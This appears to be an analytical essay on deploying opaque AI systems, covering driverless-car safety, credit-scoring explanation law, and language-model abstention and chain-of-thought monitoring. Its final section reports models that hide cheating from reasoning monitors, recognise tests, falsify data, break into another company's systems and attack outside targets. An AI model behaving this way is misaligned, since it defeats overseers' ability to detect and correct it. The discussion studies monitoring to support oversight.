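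The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports two limits of this study. The cars did not use freeways during the study period, and freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Driverless cars also often travel empty, so there are fewer people in them to hurt. This may partly explain why injury crashes fell by more than crashes overall, but it can't explain the 68% fall in crashes overall, because that figure includes crashes of empty cars.

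*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those for all human drivers and 90% lower than those for drivers of the newest models. The second comparison addresses another objection, that the average human drives an older car without automatic braking.

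None of this shows how often the cars kill. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American death rate at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. In their 2016 report *Driving to Safety*, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves against a rate of 1.09:

- 275 million miles without a single death, to show with 95% confidence that the cars are no worse (this is the rule of three)
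- 8.8 billion miles, to estimate the cars' own death rate to within 20%
- 11 billion miles, to have an 80% chance of showing that cars which really are 20% better are better at all

Waymo reached 200 million miles in February 2026. At human rates, one would expect two or three deaths over that distance, so a low count proves little.

Deciding which deaths to count is also hard. In January 2025 a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo did nothing to cause the crash. Statistics for human drivers include such crashes, so a fair comparison has to include them for Waymo too.

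Serious injuries are a better guide for now. Waymo reports 0.02 crashes involving a serious injury or worse per million miles, against 0.22 for human drivers. Over 170 million miles, that would be three or four crashes instead of about 37. Cars that avoid so many serious injuries are unlikely to kill more people than human drivers do, though they could if a rare fault caused deaths without causing many lesser injuries.

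Some of the failures so far do look unlike human ones. In December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. A Waymo wrongly predicted the pickup's path and hit it, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit it too. Two human drivers would be very unlikely to make the same mistake in a row. Waymo corrected the software and issued a recall. It later recalled over 1,200 cars in May 2025 because some had run into gates and chains at low speed, and over 3,000 that December because some had driven past stopped school buses. These recalls were software updates, which can correct every car at once but could also introduce a fault into all of them.

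Abstention is possible but much harder than in screening. When its system is uncertain, a car can slow down, request advice from a remote employee or pull over, but at 60 miles an hour it has little time for any of these. Stopping or pulling over can also be dangerous. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. During a power cut in the same city in December 2025, many Waymos stopped at dead traffic lights and blocked the streets.

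Most people near a driverless car have not agreed to the risk, which is a reason to limit it strictly. They don't need an explanation of the car's decisions while it drives, since it isn't denying them anything. Someone it injures needs to know afterwards what it detected and did, but detailed logs can provide most of that information even if nobody can interpret the network.

In a 2017 RAND report, *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and David Groves compared allowing self-driving cars once they cause 10% fewer deaths than human drivers with waiting until they cause 75% or 90% fewer. Waiting led to more deaths in nearly all of their scenarios, and in some of them to more than half a million more over several decades. This is because people keep dying in ordinary crashes during the wait, and the cars improve faster if they are on the road.

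The usual reply is that bad early crashes could turn the public against the technology. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If cars that are 10% safer drove a tenth of all miles, they would save 400 lives a year, or 2,000 over five years. Suppose that a later generation would cut deaths by 75% on half of all miles, saving 15,000 lives a year. A backlash that delayed the later cars by a single year would then lose 15,000 lives, more than seven times the 2,000 saved by starting early, so starting early would be worthwhile only if the chance of such a delay were below about 13%. The record so far is mildly encouraging, because Waymo continued to expand even though California suspended Cruise's permit after the 2023 crash and General Motors later stopped funding Cruise's taxis.

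Kalra's own earlier work points to a more awkward problem with "slightly better", which is that small improvements are hard to confirm. By the same method, it would take about 50 billion miles to have a good chance of confirming that cars with a 10% lower death rate are safer than people. Even for police-reported crashes, which happen about twice per million miles, it would take some 265 million miles. A regulator who set the bar at 10% better would in practice allow some cars that were worse. An improvement of 68% can be detected within a few million miles. The argument for early deployment is right about the harm of waiting, but a regulator would do better to require an improvement large enough to measure.

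Waymo has met that standard for injuries on city streets. The evidence supports letting it continue there and expand step by step, with each new city and type of road treated as unproven at first. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes the cars as safer "on a limited scale". This conclusion doesn't extend to other companies such as Tesla, which is testing driverless vehicles that the study did not cover.

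### Credit

Lenders have used interpretable models for decades. A traditional scorecard gives points for each fact about the applicant, such as missed payments or the length of her credit history, and the lender accepts anyone whose total reaches a cutoff.

Opaque models are slightly more accurate than scorecards. In 2015 Stefan Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on eight sets of credit data and found that several opaque ones, including random forests, predicted defaults better than logistic regression, the method behind most scorecards. In 2022 Elena Dumitrescu and colleagues added rules from very short decision trees to a logistic regression, which then did about as well as a random forest. In 2018 FICO, the credit-scoring company, held a competition to build a black box and explain it. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead and reported that it was as accurate as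 the best black box they could make from the data. Tabular foundation models may have widened the gap again, and a lender would have to test this on its own data.

Suppose a lender makes £500 million of loans a year and loses half of any loan that defaults. If an opaque model cuts the default rate from 3% to 2.9%, it saves £250,000. That is £12.50 for each of 20,000 refused applicants.

The worst result for an individual is usually a loan she can't repay, because she could lose her home. For the lender it is a recession, when a model trained on good years, whether a scorecard or a neural network, will be wrong about thousands of borrowers at once. Letting the model abstain does little harm, because an applicant can normally wait a day or two while an underwriter looks at her file.

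Credit differs from the other two cases most in the reasons that must be given for a decision. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 entitles a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, the lender must notify her within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must either give the reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be the ones that actually counted in the decision, and it isn't enough to say that she failed to reach the required score or did not meet internal standards.

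Neither the act nor the regulation makes an exception for models that are hard to explain. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said this in circulars from 2022 and 2023, adding that a lender can't just pick the closest reason on a sample form. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so anyone citing a circular should check that it is still in force. Withdrawing a circular does not remove the lender's duty, though, because a circular only interprets the law.

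Even a scorecard doesn't settle what the main reason is. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one method, including comparing the applicant with people who only just passed or with all applicants. Here is how the choice can matter:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 40 | 55 | 70 |
| Share of available credit in use | 30 | 50 | 55 |

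She lost most on credit use when compared with those who just passed (20 points against 15), but most on missed payments when compared with everyone (30 against 25). Both answers are honest, but with a scorecard she can also learn exactly how many points each change would bring, whatever else is in her file.

European law reaches a similar result through different rules. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone. Where it permits them, that person can usually request human intervention, give their side and contest the result. They also have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A lender therefore can't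 avoid the rules by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests.

In February 2025 the court ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a cheap mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

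Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers credit scoring, but only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right. Until the act's postponed duties begin, a refused applicant will do better to rely on the GDPR.

The Austrian ruling gives lenders a fairly good argument for opaque models. A lender can rerun such a model with altered data and truthfully tell an applicant that she would have been accepted with £2,000 less debt, without knowing how the model works. But dozens of different changes might have got her accepted, and the lender chooses which to mention. The advice may also be out of date by the time she reapplies if the lender has retrained the model. Li found, using simulated credit scores, that retraining could do this to SHAP explanations. And the applicant has no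 way to object that the model weighed a fact unfairly, because she learns only what would have changed the decision.

People wrongly refused by a less accurate model also have a complaint that a lender should take seriously. The lender can address most of it by sending borderline cases to an underwriter. Because the accuracy gap is so small and the duty so clear, the evidence favours an interpretable model for any decision to refuse. A lender that wants the extra accuracy could copy Buijsman's health insurer and use an opaque system only for quick approvals, leaving the other cases to staff with a readable scorecard.

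### What would reverse each verdict

In breast screening, the figure to watch is the interval-cancer rate. If a second trial or later screening rounds in Sweden showed clearly more than 20% extra interval cancers with AI, the system would fail the standard set in its own trial. The additional cancers found at screening would then appear to be mostly harmless, and the programme should return to having two radiologists read every scan, if it still has enough radiologists.

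For Waymo, the number of deaths matters most. If its cars were exactly as deadly as human drivers, at an assumed rate of 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, the chance of six or more deaths in 200 million miles would be only about 4%. Six deaths, counted the same way as for human drivers, would therefore be strong evidence that the cars kill more often than people do, and a large drop in minor injuries would not make up for that.

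In credit, the choice depends on whether the reasons given for an opaque model's decisions are reliable. A lender could test this by taking 1,000 refused applications, changing each one to address the stated reasons for refusal, and running them through both the current model and next year's version. If nearly all of them passed, and applicants could also see and dispute how the model weighed each fact, the scorecard would lose its main advantage, and even a £12.50 saving would be enough reason to switch to the opaque model.

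## Language models that admit ignorance or show their reasoning

A credit model gives one of two answers, so the lender has to arrange referrals and reasons separately. A language model writes free text, so it can write "I don't know" instead of an answer, and it can write out its reasoning before answering. Suppose the hospital wants a language model to answer its doctors' questions about drug doses. The neural network that produces the text is as opaque as the one that reads mammograms, so the hospital needs to know whether the model writes "I don't know" when it should, and how reliably its written reasoning describes what produced the answer.

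### Why the usual tests reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They trace such inventions to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns from a large collection of text. Some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model can be expected to invent at least about 20% of birthdays after this stage. The reasoning is related to the Good-Turing estimate for unseen kinds of failure.

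In the second stage, developers refine the model and judge their progress largely by benchmarks. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth may give some credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer that contains made-up information.

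Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is above t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this target, but its formula gives 3.) A model with an 80% chance of being right then expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. With a 70% chance it expects −0.2 and should abstain. This is Chow's rule in the form of a marking scheme.

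Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 questions. On the other 30, the first abstains and the second guesses, getting 9 right and 21 wrong.

| Confidence target | Points lost per wrong answer | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the usual scoring) | 0 | 70 | 79 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 70 | 58 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 70 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 70 | −110 |

Kalai and colleagues want the established benchmarks to adopt such targets, because a separate test for made-up answers would have little influence while the main leaderboards still rewarded guessing. They also want the target stated openly. A model can then adjust its answers to each target, and testers can check whether it does by comparing its error rates at different targets.

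The hospital can test models this way before the benchmarks change, using a target of 0.95 if a wrong dose does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good. But the scheme deducts the same amount for every mistake, so a tenfold overdose counts no more than a slightly low dose. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a long answer may contain several errors of differing importance. Their explanation is an argument about incentives, and they did not train a model under the new scoring to measure how much less it invents.

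### How well models abstain

AbstentionBench, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta published in 2025, tests whether models abstain when they should. Its 20 datasets include questions that have no known answer, rest on a false premise or leave out a necessary fact. Among the 20 models tested, larger ones were hardly better at abstaining than small ones, and extra training in reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average. Newer models have since replaced those, but a hospital still shouldn't assume that a model with higher test scores is better at recognising what it can't answer.

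Training can make models better at judging which questions they can answer, at least in small models. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, had six open models decide, before attempting each question, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. Instructions alone did not produce reliable choices. Training the models to copy the correct choice badly damaged their other skills. Models trained this way to output only the choice kept on average 34% of their ability in mathematics and 20% in science. Reinforcement learning, which gave the model 1 point for a correct choice and took away 1 for a wrong one, preserved nearly all of their ability in both subjects. In one 4-billion-parameter model, it also raised a score for the quality of the choices (1 is perfect) from 0.51 to 0.80 in mathematics and from 0.42 to 0.64 in science.

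A model can abstain on the right share of questions but choose the wrong ones. One of Yang and colleagues' models attempted 82.4% of the mathematics problems and could solve 81.8%, but 21% of its decisions about whether to attempt a problem were wrong. Their standard was also generous, since they counted a mathematics problem as solvable if the model succeeded once in five attempts. A model could therefore be counted as right to attempt a problem it would get wrong four times out of five, which matters for a user such as a doctor, who normally asks a question only once.

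A more cautious model also gives fewer correct answers. In *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a small added network uses a language model's internal state to estimate, as the model writes, the chance that its final answer will be right. The model stops writing when the estimate falls below a set value. On olympiad mathematics problems, one model was right 43% of the time when it answered everything. When it declined 90% of the problems, it was right on 91% of the rest. The best rival method reached 75%.

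On 1,000 such problems, the model would give 430 right answers and 570 wrong ones without abstention, and 91 right and 9 wrong with it. Abstention would prevent 561 wrong answers but also lose 339 right ones. This is clearly worthwhile at a confidence target of 0.75, since only 38% of the declined answers would have been right. A mathematician who can check a proposed answer in a minute would be better off without abstention. These were small models on hard problems, so the percentages can't be used to predict how the best current systems would perform.

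Abstention may still matter more than the choice of model. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) tested six language models on scientific claims and biomedical questions. Accuracy differed only modestly between the models, but withholding low-confidence answers cut errors substantially while still answering a moderate share of cases. A separate program compared each part of a claim with sentences from the source and measured how strongly they supported or contradicted it, so the method did not rely on the models' own statements of confidence. A hospital could run the same check against its own drug guide. But Abdaljalil and colleagues set no penalty for abstaining, which would make a system that never answers the best one, so the hospital has to penalize unnecessary abstentions.

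It can do this with a test of its own. Suppose its drug guide answers 900 of the 1,000 test questions, and the other 100 have no answer, such as questions about a drug that doesn't exist. A model that abstains on 95 of those 100 looks safe. But if it also abstains on 450 of the 900 that have answers, doctors will have to look up half the doses themselves and may soon stop using it.

### What a chain of thought leaves out

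A *chain of thought* is the text of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. For a question about a dose, the steps might be that the patient's kidneys work poorly, that the drug leaves the body through the kidneys, and that the usual dose should therefore be reduced. A doctor can check each of these steps, but not the millions or billions of numbers inside the network. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several competing AI companies and outside institutes called such checking a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety.

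Written reasoning is fragile partly because models don't always need it. Mass General's *The AI Black Box* (2025) distinguishes hard medical problems, which a model can solve only by working through written steps, from easy ones, where the explanation is a learned habit. The model could lose that habit without becoming less accurate.

The written reasoning can also misdescribe what produced the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes two ordinary ways this happens. A model may in effect settle on an answer first and then write a plausible justification, which is little better than a post hoc explanation. Or it may need the extra writing to reach the answer, but the words don't describe the calculation that the writing makes possible. Researchers can look for the first problem by adding a clue that changes the answer and checking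 whether the reasoning mentions it. They can look for the second by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer gets worse as expected.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports experiments in which a model's written reasoning sometimes failed to reveal what had influenced its answer, even on tasks where the model needed to write that reasoning. The study covered only harmless behaviour, so dangerous behaviour may be easier or harder to spot. Its scoring also has a weakness, because a model could get full marks by listing every fact in the question as an influence.

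### Measuring monitorability

Developers therefore measure a more limited property called *monitorability*, which is how well a monitor (a person or another model) can use the reasoning to tell whether a model is doing something dangerous. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates this from whether the reasoning matches the calculation. Reasoning that leaves out most of the calculation may still include the step a monitor needs to see.

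OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the safety tests for the most capable model that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had widely released by then. A second model acts as the monitor in three kinds of test:

- The testers add something to the task, such as a hint, and ask whether it influenced the answer.
- They give the model a problem with few possible solutions and ask which steps it took.
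- They measure some property of the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, and ask the monitor to predict it.

The score, called g-mean², is the share of bad cases that the monitor detects multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that detects 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores zero, although it would be 99.5% accurate if only 5 cases in 1,000 were bad.

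OpenAI repeats the tests with different material in front of the monitor. Comparing a monitor that reads everything with one that sees only actions and answers shows how much the reasoning adds. In general it adds a lot, but less reliably for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| What the monitor reads | Astra's monitorability compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning |
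| Actions and answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths of output |

OpenAI calls this a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". Most of the decrease comes from Astra's shorter reasoning, which is sometimes nearly empty. When the testers compared longer pieces of reasoning of similar length, most of the gap closed. Flaws in the tests account for part of the improvement in the middle row.

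One remaining gap would worry a hospital. In a test with health questions that included a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent medical justification. Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a doctor might have learned more from the answer than from the reasoning.

Astra can also do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could. Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can complete this way may be about ten times as long. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer a setting that turns reasoning off, but a model that relies less on written reasoning doesn't need to write out as many of the important steps.

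The third change is that Astra has more control over the form of its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In an earlier study, OpenAI had found that models struggled to do this and concluded that such control was unlikely to be a major risk at the time. Astra's ability gives a monitor less reason to trust reasoning that looks innocent, though it is not evidence that Astra normally disguises its reasoning.

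### The monitorability tax

OpenAI researchers found that rewarding a model for reasoning that a monitor approves of improved its behaviour at first. Under stronger training pressure, the model kept cheating but its reasoning no longer revealed this. The researchers suggested that developers might have to give up the benefits of such training to keep the reasoning informative, and called this loss a *monitorability tax*. A customer accepts a similar loss by choosing a weaker, slower or more expensive model because its reasoning is easier to check.

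Making a model's reasoning more informative doesn't always require a tradeoff. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes how training on tasks with checkable answers can do this without anyone aiming for it. But this effect evidently has limits, since Astra's control over its reasoning grew during its reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives some idea of how much a customer would give up by choosing Sol over Astra. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task in a simulation, while Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Over 1,000 tasks, keeping Sol would mean about 69 fewer successes and 580 more hours of running time.

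A model's reasoning can help people recognise failures that are hard to identify from its actions alone. If a model checks prescriptions badly, a monitor that sees only the result can't easily tell whether the model lacked the ability or deliberately held back. The reasoning might show which. It can also reveal dangerous plans early. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Davies and Bearman report OpenAI's view that its monitoring of reasoning would probably have caught this if it had been running.

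Tests before release also cannot fully replace monitoring, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Astra for deception, found remarks about being tested in 41.1% of Astra's reasoning samples at one high setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo therefore did not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in the tests as substantial evidence of how it would behave outside them.

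Keeping models' reasoning readable is also a collective problem. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers of the network repeatedly so that the model can do more reasoning between written words. The experts feared that competitors would extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI has not clearly confirmed the design, and it is fairly sure that design changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. But Davies and Bearman point out that each developer may hesitate to make sacrifices for monitorability without assurance that its competitors will do the same. They recommend that all developers publish comparable measurements. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an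 industry standard.

A model that is easier to monitor may also misbehave more, as a comparison of Sol with the harder-to-monitor Astra suggests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks. Apollo found a much bigger difference in one test, where Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs and Sol in 36%.

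Suppose Sol does something seriously wrong in 20 of 100,000 tasks and Astra in 10. If the monitor misses 10% of Sol's cases and 15% of Astra's, it misses 2 of Sol's and 1.5 of Astra's. Because Astra misbehaves half as often, it is worse only if the monitor's miss rate for Astra is more than double its miss rate for Sol. Many of the most destructive actions would also be obvious even if the monitor couldn't see the model's reasoning, according to OpenAI's tests.

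A customer who chooses a model because it shows its reasoning might also lose that benefit later. The commentary *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* predicts that within a year, chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do what people now rely on it to do. OpenAI is studying alternatives, including monitors that read signals inside the network. Mass General warns that reasoning may give doctors false confidence when it is only partly informative.

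The comparison of misbehaviour is the strongest of these points, but the simulation is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The figure counts flags, so a model whose misbehaviour is harder to see will receive fewer even if it misbehaves just as often. Astra's actions were easier to judge than Sol's, so poor visibility is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though it could explain some of it. The Apollo result avoids this problem if the testers could check the data labels directly, but it comes from one simulated task and a model that often recognised that it was being tested.

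### What a deployer can do

For questions about doses, the hospital should probably not give up much speed or capability to get readable reasoning. A doctor can check the answer against the drug guide, so it matters more that the model is accurate, declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong, and cites the right page. When an agent changes prescriptions overnight, nobody checks each action before it takes effect. The hospital then has good reason to accept a slower or somewhat weaker model, if the supplier can show that monitoring catches more of its serious mistakes.

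A cheaper option may be to keep the better model and pay for longer reasoning. Most of Astra's deficit disappeared when it reasoned for longer, so the hospital should ask for monitoring results at the exact setting it intends to use. It should also state the agent's limits explicitly. In simulated security exercises that did not mention whether internet access was allowed, the AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. A rate of 1 in 250 would still be far too high for an agent that alters prescriptions thousands of times a year.

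The hospital may not be able to read the reasoning it is paying for. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares how much reasoning three large suppliers give to customers' software. Anthropic can provide the full reasoning, a summary or neither. OpenAI provides only summaries, and Google shows the reasoning in its own console but withholds it from customers' programs. A summary is another account written by a model, and it may omit a sentence that would have alarmed a doctor. Customers who get only summaries have to rely on the supplier's monitoring, so their contract should require the supplier to report the results.

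OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 despite the fall in monitorability, because its tests indicated that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. It added monitoring of actions and reasoning whenever customers' versions use outside tools. OpenAI says it will not let monitorability decline further beyond a limit, which it did not specify, without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations.
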